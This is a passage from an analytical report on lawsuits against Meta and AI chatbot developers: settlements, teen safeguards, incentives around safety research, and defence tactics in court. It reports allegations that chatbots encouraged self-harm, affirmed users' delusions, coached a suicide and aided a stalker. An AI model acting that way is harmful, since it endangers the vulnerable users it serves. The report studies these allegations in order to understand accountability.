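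The clause addresses the problem that had stopped Judge Biedscheid, who could not bind companies that were not in his court and feared that teenagers would switch apps. The attorneys general could not bind those companies either, but they agreed on payments that give everyone a reason to try to bring them in. If the rivals join, the states collect up to $10.6 billion more, half from Meta and half from the rivals. If the rivals refuse, Meta keeps its $5.3 billion and the looser two-hour limit.

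Meta does reasonably well in both cases. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, observe that the deal could push rivals into the same restrictions while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact. A law scholar argued similarly in Fortune (2026), calling the settlement a small tax on Meta and a way to box in its competitors. Gioino compares it with the 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies, which let signatories pay less if they lost customers to companies that had not signed. Meta, by contrast, pays more when its competitors are under the same rules and is better able to afford it.

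TikTok and YouTube did not immediately say whether they would join. AEI, a free-market think tank, says they can either pay about $5.3 billion and change their designs now, or face lawsuits later while Meta presents itself as the industry's standard-setter. The threat of lawsuits is real, since several attorneys general said publicly that other companies would be next.

The settlement did not resolve lawsuits by individuals and school districts. Jury selection in the second state test trial, against Meta and Snap, began in Los Angeles on 28 October. Meta settled two days later (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with two plaintiffs on 2 November, which ended the trial before a jury had heard any evidence (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). K.G.M. therefore still appears to be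 the only individual who has taken a social media addiction claim to a verdict. The next school district trial, Tucson's, is due in January 2027.

### A safety change or a price?

Meta accepted both, and the safety terms are more substantial than anything the courts had imposed on it. The limit of two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, a third less than Judge Biedscheid allowed. Locking teenagers out overnight also goes much further than silencing their notifications. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims over missing time limits and night-time blocks. The states still obtained several of these measures, which injured families could not demand in her court, because a defendant can agree to things that a judge may have no power to order.

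The price was low for a company of Meta's size. If Meta pays the guaranteed $12.1 billion evenly over ten years, the annual payment will be about $1.2 billion, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. At a 5% interest rate, those payments are worth about $9.3 billion today, or about 17 days of revenue. The maximum of $17.1 billion is about 1% of Meta's market value.

The settlement was smaller still relative to the states' demands. The Week's *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal* reports that the four states in the Oakland trial were seeking roughly $200 billion. California expects at least $1.5 billion and New Jersey at least $525 million. If Colorado and Kentucky receive no more than New Jersey, the four will share about $3 billion, or 1.5% of what they asked for. This is still not a bad bargain for them, because appeal judges would probably have cut a $200 billion award heavily.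 Meta had told the court that it could face penalties of $1.4 trillion, close to the company's entire value, but legal experts thought that sum unlikely or even impossible.

Rob Lalka, a business professor whom Gioino interviewed, calculated that New Mexico's judgment comes to about $445 per resident, against $40 to $50 per resident for the national settlement. New Mexico went to trial and won about ten times as much money per resident as the states that settled, if the awards survive any appeal, but it got weaker limits on teenagers' use. This is roughly what one would expect if Meta cared more about the precedent and the size of the payments than about limits on teenagers' use. Meta may also have found it easier to agree to restrictions that might one day cover its competitors.

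The payments do little to encourage further safety. Meta owes the guaranteed sum whether or not its apps become safer, and the conditional sum depends on its rivals' conduct, not on how many children are harmed. The New Mexico fund is fixed too. In the terms of the ten-state example, these costs do not fall when the firm adds a safeguard. The incentive has to come from the restrictions, the penalties for breaking them, and the thousands of private lawsuits that remain. Those lawsuits may become easier to win. Jess Nall, a lawyer who has long defended technology companies, told Gioino that agreeing to change the platforms is close to admitting that the old ones were a problem.

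Several features that the states blamed for addiction have survived. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, notes that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Teenagers can turn off personalised recommendations, but they have to choose to, and Meta's record with optional tools is poor. Platformer recounts testimony from the Oakland trial that only 0.165% of teenagers turned on an Instagram feature prompting them to take breaks. When the witness raised this with his manager, the manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against lawsuits. A firm that adds a safeguard mainly for use in court has little reason to check whether anyone uses it. The settlement's default limits are a clear improvement because they apply unless a teenager acts to get out of them.

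Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, after the states sued but well before any verdict, and had promoted them in more than 3,500 national television commercials since November 2025. The campaign paused in January and resumed as jury selection began in Oakland. Judge Biedscheid acknowledged that Meta had significantly improved its protections while the New Mexico case was under way. But journalists, Congress and foreign governments were also pressing Meta for the same changes, and James Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the August settlement partly to a bill pending in California.

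Even so, the case for a litigation effect is stronger here than it was for Tesla. Meta agreed to the strictest limits during a trial, in a settlement with the plaintiffs, less than three weeks after a judge had ordered weaker ones. No regulator had required a two-hour limit. The number of governments suing at once probably influenced Meta more than the disagreement among courts did, because Meta could have absorbed a loss in New Mexico or left the state, but could not have done the same in 47 states.

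It will take some time to find out whether teenagers are safer as a result, and the public may not see the best evidence. An auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and staff, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of technology safety workers, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

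## Have lawsuits led AI developers to make their systems safer?

Lawsuits clearly helped to produce Meta's two-hour limit for teenagers, which came out of a settlement. AI developers have mostly announced safeguards on their own, often within days or weeks of a lawsuit, but journalists, regulators and legislators were asking for much the same things at the time. Chatbot injury cases have apparently not yet reached a verdict, so developers have been responding to complaints, early rulings and the prospect of trials.

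| Date | Suits and rulings | Safety changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI restricts sexual chats with minors |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | OpenAI lists planned safeguards (26th) |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls (29th) |
| October 2025 | | Meta announces parental controls for AI characters (17th); OpenAI reports better crisis responses (27th) |
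| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s (25th) |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle Garcia's case and four others | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages (20th); Meta pauses teenagers' access to AI characters (23rd) |
| February 2026 | Judge Murphy coordinates 12 suits against OpenAI (3rd) | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT (13th) |
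| March 2026 | Joel Gavalas sues Google; Meta loses two social media trials | |
| April 2026 | A judge orders OpenAI to keep one user's account blocked (13th) | Google adds a crisis interface to Gemini (7th) |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact (7th) |
| August 2026 | New Mexico judge restricts Meta's chatbots (6th); Meta settles with the states (26th) | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens (18th) |
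| October and November 2026 | Ten more states sue OpenAI | |

### Character.AI

Character.AI changed its app on the day Garcia sued. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the changes aimed to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots. The changes probably did not go far enough, because Kentucky's attorney general, who has also sued the company, alleges that its chatbots were still encouraging users to starve and injure themselves in 2025.

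On 29 October 2025 the company announced a much bigger change. Fortune (2025) reported that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November and could chat for only two hours a day until then. They could still read old conversations and make videos with the characters. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* explains that the company planned to analyse users' conversations and linked social media accounts to catch minors who had lied about their age. Fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million users had said they were under 18, so the company stood to lose at most 2 million declared users, plus any others it caught.

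Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the age checks would work. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026), Oberoi tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour Kentucky alleges. This result is mildly encouraging, though one reporter can test only a few conversations.

### OpenAI

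On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that first points a suicidal user to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. The company had meant to wait until its next major update to share more, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner.

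The suit may have sped up the announcement more than the safety work. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had already discussed users in distress on 4 August. GPT-5, released that month, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the lawsuits. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and described the work as already under way.

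OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory, and receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Both have to agree to the link, so the controls don't help a teenager who hides the app. Meta's poor record with optional tools suggests that few families would use them.

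Age prediction fixed part of that problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age and the times of day the person is active. If the user seems to be under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT automatically applies stricter settings. Adults given these settings by mistake can verify their age with a selfie.

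The best evidence of a safety gain is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain the model and estimated that this cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80% in several areas of mental health. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests, and its clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the baseline was the 15 August version of GPT-5, which predates the Raine suit, and the improvement seems too large to come from grading alone.

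OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o looks odd given the same tests. Clinicians found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, and OpenAI published this in October 2025. Yet it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, more than five months after the Raine suit, although it redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models. It had already withdrawn GPT-4o in August 2025, but brought it back when paying users complained.

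When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it did not mention safety or the lawsuits. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had the warmth people liked (OpenAI, 2026). With about 900 million weekly users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Other companies could keep building products with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still listed it as available to them months later. A company that mainly feared liability would probably have removed the model from ChatGPT sooner.

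### Google and Meta

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, 36, alleging that Gemini had drawn him into an imagined war. Google answered that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

About a month later, Google added a one-touch link to crisis hotlines that stays visible for the rest of a conversation. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) also announced $30 million for hotlines over three years and described training Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. They did not mention the suit. The changes closely match its allegations, but Google may also have been catching up with OpenAI, which had trained its model six months earlier to avoid affirming delusions.

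Meta made its main change just before a trial. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, had promised that parents could turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters. On 23 January 2026, Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide, saying it was building a better version. *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the company's Los Angeles trial was due to begin the following week. That case concerned Instagram's design rather than chatbots, but Meta had an obvious interest in keeping teenagers' chats with AI characters out of the news during jury selection.

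### Other explanations for the changes

The effects of press coverage and lawsuits are difficult to separate because complaints give journalists material for stories. The Raines' complaint said ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law, and journalists could quote it the same day. Reporters also uncovered some problems on their own. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Common Sense Media later called for nobody under 18 to use Meta AI.

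Dates can rule out some of the other explanations. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. OpenAI had promised parental controls nine days earlier, so the inquiry cannot have prompted that promise. It could well have influenced Character.AI's decision seven weeks later to ban teens from talking to its chatbots. Fortune's *Character.AI bans teen chats amid lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny* notes that the company was one of the seven. Character.AI's announcement, as quoted by Movieguide, gave news reports and regulators' questions as reasons for the ban, and BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* adds feedback from parents and safety experts.

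California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The law could explain companies' crisis plans and break reminders. It does not require companies to predict ages or exclude minors, and Character.AI announced its ban on minors only 16 days after the governor signed the law. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes reminders after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, which is also stricter than the law.

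Pressure from state attorneys general explains OpenAI's parental controls at least as well as the Raines' lawsuit does. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned that they would hold AI companies responsible for harming children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had special leverage over OpenAI because they were reviewing its plan to restructure its business. They wrote to the company about the deaths in early September, and OpenAI credited both offices with helping to shape the controls.

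Commercial motives partly explain OpenAI's age prediction system. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content, which requires keeping teenagers out. The company wrote that the system would let it "treat adults like adults". Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, suggests that the homework features could help OpenAI sell to schools. A safeguard can serve several purposes, and age prediction protects teenagers even if OpenAI built it partly for commercial reasons.

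Companies' statements about their motives are weak evidence, because a defendant has reasons not to credit a lawsuit. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) covered both safety and litigation news and promised to keep improving the company's technology "independent of any litigation". Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's similar rule does not cover strict liability claims. Jurors in the San Francisco cases may therefore hear about OpenAI's later safeguards, while a federal jury deciding a similar claim probably would not.

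That could discourage developers from fixing their products in the state where they face the most suits. The *Ault* court thought this unrealistic, because a mass producer that left a flaw in place would invite many more lawsuits. OpenAI kept adding safeguards while the San Francisco cases were pending, which supports the court's view.

Internal company records would be better evidence, because they could show when OpenAI began work on parental controls. If engineers had scheduled the controls for September before 26 August, the Raine suit changed little, but it changed a lot if a team started work that week. Lawyers in the San Francisco cases can demand such records, though a court may keep them confidential.

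Comparing developers that families have sued with those they have not would also help show whether lawsuits make a difference. Anthropic does not appear to have faced a suit over a user's death by December 2025, when it described a system that detects signs of suicide risk in conversations and shows users where to get help. This suggests that some safeguards would have spread without lawsuits. But Anthropic could read the complaints against its competitors, so it may also have acted out of fear of being sued. Viscusi and Moore's research covered many manufacturers whose liability costs varied widely, whereas only a handful of companies make popular chatbots, and most of them came under pressure within the same few months.

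Character.AI's bankruptcy may soon provide a better test. The company filed on 12 October 2026 after significant revenue struggles and several suits over minors' deaths, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. A buyer might want teenage users back, and if it reopened the chats to them once the old suits were resolved, that would suggest that Character.AI had closed the chats mainly because of the lawsuits.

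The evidence that lawsuits had an effect is strongest for Character.AI, a small company that gave up a group of its users while families were suing it over users in that group. Lawsuits probably hastened OpenAI's crisis work and parental controls, but its decision on GPT-4o looks mostly commercial. For Google and Meta, there is little evidence besides timing.

Courts have rarely ordered a safety measure directly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked until a further hearing in May. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued.

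### Worldwide changes

Developers have made these changes almost everywhere, not just in the states with lawsuits. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists Character.AI's ban as applying to Australian users, and Meta paused its AI characters globally. ChatGPT for Teens reached users around the world on 18 August 2026, with Australia following in September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). The remaining differences mostly reflect regulation or language. OpenAI delayed age prediction in the European Union because of local requirements, and Meta planned to start its parental controls in four English-speaking countries.

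A developer would save little by making a separate version for lenient states, as in the ten-state example, because retraining a model costs about the same however many people use it. The weaker version would expose teenagers in those states to harm for almost no benefit to the company. Bad publicity also spreads across borders, and people abroad can sue, as the Habib family did from Lebanon. A safeguard that covered only Americans would not have protected the company from that suit.

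Users in states with lenient law therefore get the safeguards that developers build under pressure from stricter places, much as Klerman described for ordinary products. Inconsistent court outcomes have not made chatbots visibly different from one jurisdiction to another.

### Harms that juries can see

Almost all the changes in the timeline concern suicide, sexual content, delusions or minors. In these cases a family can name the victim and show a jury the transcript. Some newer measures follow newer lawsuits. In July 2026, after families had sued over school and university shootings, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans their teenager's linked account for violent activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can name a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify.

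The states' complaints cover much more, including poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, and agents that commit computer crimes against the user's wishes (Bernard and Hendrix). The timeline contains little about tax advice or computer crimes. ChatGPT for Teens does address critical thinking by recognising when a student is trying to skip the work and offering step-by-step help instead (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). No court had required this, so demand from parents and schools seems the likelier reason.

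Liability should do the least to deter catastrophic risks, because no one can sue over a disaster before it happens and the developer might be unable to pay the damages afterward. OpenAI has slowed some of its model development to meet higher safety standards, though it stressed that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. The families' lawsuits probably did not cause the slowdown, because they concern what a released chatbot wrote to particular people, not how the company trains its next model.

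Even for visible harms, the safeguards remain incomplete. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* notes that OpenAI's automated systems can make mistakes and do not give parents complete oversight. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, calls the safeguards insufficient. The safeguards have not ended the lawsuits either. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, demanding stronger protections and $2.035 billion (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Suits can concern injuries that happened before a safeguard was added, so the number of suits is a poor measure of how safe ChatGPT is now.

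### Reasons not to investigate

Lawsuits can also discourage safety research. Plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal studies, and any that found a danger help to prove that the company knew about it. The company's knowledge matters most for punitive damages.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its chatbot has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million study would show whether the flaw exists and, if it does, a $30 million fix would prevent 80% of the harm. The table shows the developer's average cost, excluding punitive damages.

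| What the developer does | Courts make it pay for all the harm | Courts make it pay for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Does no study | $20m | $6m |
| Does the study and fixes any flaw | $11m | $8.2m |
| Does the study and leaves any flaw | $21m | $7m |

If courts always make the developer pay for the harm, doing the study saves it $9 million. If they make it pay for only 30% of the harm, skipping the study is the cheapest choice. Punitive damages for known dangers strengthen the incentive to skip it. An expected punitive award of more than $6 million would lead a developer that had found the flaw to fix it, but the developer can avoid both the award and the repair bill by not doing the study. To make the study worthwhile, courts would have to impose an expected penalty of more than $11 million for failing to look when a flaw exists.

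Meta's experience shows why lawyers worry that a company's internal research will be used against it in court. In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts alleged that a 2020 study by Meta and the survey company Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta says the study's method was flawed, but the plaintiffs present it as proof that the company knew its products were harmful. Lawyers for K.G.M. also showed internal Meta documents to the jury that awarded her punitive damages. Such documents counted against Meta in New Mexico too.

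There is some direct evidence of lawyers restricting research. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not keep those communications secret as legal advice, so attempts to avoid a damaging record can produce more damaging evidence.

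AI developers face the same problem with monitoring. The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI's system, which flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. In the stalking case, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it in August 2025, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. Neither allegation would be possible without OpenAI's monitoring. The states' October complaints likewise draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

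Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that the law also penalises ignorance. Strict liability applies regardless of what the maker knew, and the duty to warn covers risks it should have known about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products. A jury may also take a company's failure to study an obvious danger as a sign of indifference. These arguments are strong when the danger is well known, as suicide risk now is for chatbots. They are weaker when nobody has thought of the danger, because the plaintiff has to show what a reasonable study would have found.

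Litigation has not stopped OpenAI's safety research altogether. Two months after the Raine suit, the company published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people. OpenAI's safety reports for its models now also include tests of how the models treat under-18s. But outsiders can see only the research that a company chooses to do and release, so they cannot tell which studies it decided against.

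Whether lawsuits lead AI developers to make their systems safer may depend partly on whether courts treat chatbots as products. In a 2012 model, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that, under negligence, requiring firms to disclose what they learn about a risk can lead them to study it less, because they can no longer stay silent about bad results. This problem disappears under strict liability, because the firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk. If some courts decide that chatbots are services and allow only negligence claims, what a developer knew will matter more in those courts, and developers will have more reason to avoid learning about risks.

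## How do AI developers use litigation strategy?

A developer can lower its expected liability without changing its system. It can settle the cases it expects to lose, steer the rest towards a preferred court, argue that chatbots fall outside product liability law, and pass losses on to insurers. In the ten-state example, the firm spent money on lawyers instead of the safeguard because the lawyers halved its payments whether or not its product was safe.

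Some defences work only if the firm has built the safeguard. Suppose the same $10 million buys a defence that cuts payments by three-quarters with the safeguard but fails without it. The firm would then spend $30 million on the safeguard and $10 million on lawyers, and pay out $6 million. The total of $46 million is less than the cost of doing nothing ($60 million) or of building the safeguard without the lawyers ($54 million). But if the firm can also buy the defence that always halves payments, it will choose that one and skip the safeguard, for a total of $40 million. The effect of a legal strategy on safety therefore depends largely on whether a safer system makes the strategy work better.

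### Settling before a precedent forms

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google had agreed to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but the terms were not available, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

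After losing most of their motion to dismiss in *Garcia*, Character.AI and Google asked for an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that Judge Conway refused, partly because the case would go forward even if the appeal court reversed her. To get a better ruling on appeal, the companies would first have had to hand over internal documents and probably face a jury.

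The law professor Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) why companies in this position often settle. He contrasted "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, with "repeat players", who face many similar cases. A one-shotter wants the best result in its own case. A repeat player also cares about the rule the case leaves behind, so it tends to settle where it expects a bad rule and fight where it expects a good one. (It can also lobby for the rule it wants, as AI developers do in Congress.)

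A developer facing many similar claims has reason to settle the cases it will probably lose and try the ones it will probably win. Suppose a family suing a developer would collect $3 million if it won at trial, each side would spend $300,000 on the trial, and 100 similar claims are pending. A ruling for the family would add $500,000 to the cost of each pending claim, and a ruling for the developer would subtract $500,000. If both sides give the family a 70% chance, the developer expects to lose $2.4 million on the trial itself and $20 million on the other claims. It would pay up to $22.4 million to settle, and the family should accept anything above $1.8 million. If both sides give the family a 30% chance, the developer expects a ruling to save it $20 million on the other claims, so it will refuse any sum the family would take. In Priest and Klein's simple model, both cases would settle because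 the two sides agree about the odds. When developers settle only their weak cases, competitors see the favourable rulings but not the confidential payments, so they may underestimate what an unsafe product will cost them.

Galanter's theory fits Google better than Character.AI. Google employs both of Character.AI's founders, and a father sued it over its own chatbot, Gemini, two months after the settlement. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, reports that Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. A company losing that much money might settle simply because it cannot afford a trial. Settling also left Judge Conway's ruling in place, so other plaintiffs can still cite it.

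The families also had a repeat player, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, who represented the plaintiffs in all five cases. A lawyer with many similar clients could gain from an appeals court ruling that chatbots are products. But clients decide whether to settle, and a bereaved parent has no obligation to hold out to benefit future plaintiffs.

State governments are harder to settle with quietly. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January, the day after the filing in *Garcia*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first chatbot harm case by a state.

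Early settlement also has advantages for victims. Garcia had an agreement about fifteen months after she sued, while the Benavides family is still waiting for Tesla's money more than seven years after the crash. Garcia's case may not have been resolved as quickly as this suggests, because the court dismissed it only in October 2026 (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and bankruptcy law can sometimes force creditors to return payments they received in the preceding 90 days. The dates when the families were due to be paid and Google's share of the money are not public.

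A settlement can also include safety terms, as Meta's did. It is unknown whether the Character.AI settlements include any, but there is a hint that they do not. Bot Mutiny reports that the attorneys general, in a notice to the bankruptcy court, called the company's ban on open-ended chats for minors voluntary and said that a purchaser could reverse it. They would have had less reason to say so if the company had promised the families to keep the ban, although they may not have seen the settlement terms.

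The states had tried to negotiate binding terms but had not reached agreement when the company filed. The states then asked that any buyer meet nine conditions, including checking ages using more than a declared birthdate, limiting minors' open-ended chats and providing crisis safeguards. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the 48-page form contract for bidders included none of them.

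Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), no accounts of users under 18 will pass to the buyer, which is committed to keeping Character.ai's safety standards. That is somewhat reassuring, but the states say Character.ai probably misclassified many minors as adults. The judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still add conditions.

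Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer should generally owe nothing for past injuries, though it could still be sued over new ones. People with unpaid claims would share the proceeds with the other creditors. The two bids come to about $52 million in cash, less than the company spent on computing in the first eight months of 2026. This is Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay. The buyer's incentives are probably better than the seller's were.

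### Choosing the court

In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, OpenAI tried to get out of federal court, although defendants usually try to get out of state court. Emily Lyons, who administers Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, filed the federal suit in December 2025 over his suicide. His mother's estate had already sued in state court in San Francisco over her killing.

OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. He refused on 13 April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A failure-to-warn claim, for instance, depends on which risk the company knew about, and knowing that ChatGPT might encourage violence against others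 is different from knowing that it might encourage self-harm. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law by suggesting that he had to defer.

OpenAI's preference makes sense because it is based in California and so generally cannot remove the San Francisco cases to federal court. Since it has to defend those cases anyway, a separate federal case adds a second round of evidence and a second judge, who could be the first to rule on whether ChatGPT is a product.

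Putting the cases before one judge would make outcomes more consistent, but it could either raise or lower what OpenAI expects to pay. Coordination saves OpenAI money on its defence, but it also lets plaintiffs share documents and experts, so their lawyers can afford to bring claims that would not be worth bringing alone. The clearer effect is delay. Judge Murphy paused the San Francisco cases on 3 February 2026, and ten days later OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind many of them, from ChatGPT. A verdict in those cases would concern a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose, though it could still influence how OpenAI trains its next model to handle flattery or long conversations.

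A defendant in a distant federal court can also ask for a transfer to a more convenient one. Normally the first state's law still applies after the transfer. But in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) the US Supreme Court held that if a contract between the parties names a court, the case should usually go there and the new court should apply its own rules for choosing the law. OpenAI's terms of use name the courts of San Francisco and the law of California. The clause can bring a user's case to OpenAI's home courts, but California's law is among the most generous to plaintiffs, so the company gains uniformity more than leniency. The clause also does little against people who never agreed to it, such as the Florida State University victims.

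Plaintiffs also choose where to sue, and many who live elsewhere sue in OpenAI's home courts. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued in California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

OpenAI could answer that a foreign court is the better place for such a case. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the families of two Scandinavian patients sued the Californian maker of their heart valves in California, and the state's Supreme Court upheld an order pausing the cases so that they could be heard in Norway and Sweden. It reasoned that judgments for Californian plaintiffs would deter the company enough. That is doubtful in economic terms, because the firm in the ten-state example builds the safeguard when injuries in three states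 count but not when only two do. If a chatbot's foreign users cannot sue in America and their own courts award much less, the developer will leave a large share of the harm out of its calculation.

### What the developer calls its system

Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written by defence lawyers, describes a two-phase defence. The developer first argues that Section 230 or the First Amendment blocks the claim. If that fails, the developer disputes injury, causation and whether a feasible safer design existed.

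OpenAI's argument in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product is all-or-nothing, like the immunity defences. If a court accepts it, OpenAI escapes strict liability regardless of its safeguards, and only the remaining negligence claims depend on how carefully it behaved. A ruling that chatbot output is fully protected speech could defeat negligence claims too.

States' rules on injury can have a similar effect. Arnold & Porter cite *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025), in which a federal judge dismissed claims that a gambling app's design had caused addiction, because New York law requires a physical injury in product cases. On that reading, a New Yorker might have no product claim if a chatbot reinforced their delusion but caused them no physical harm.

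Lawyers also describe past rulings to suit their clients. Arnold & Porter understates *Garcia* by saying it left open whether the chatbot was a product, and Tech Justice Law overstates the ruling.

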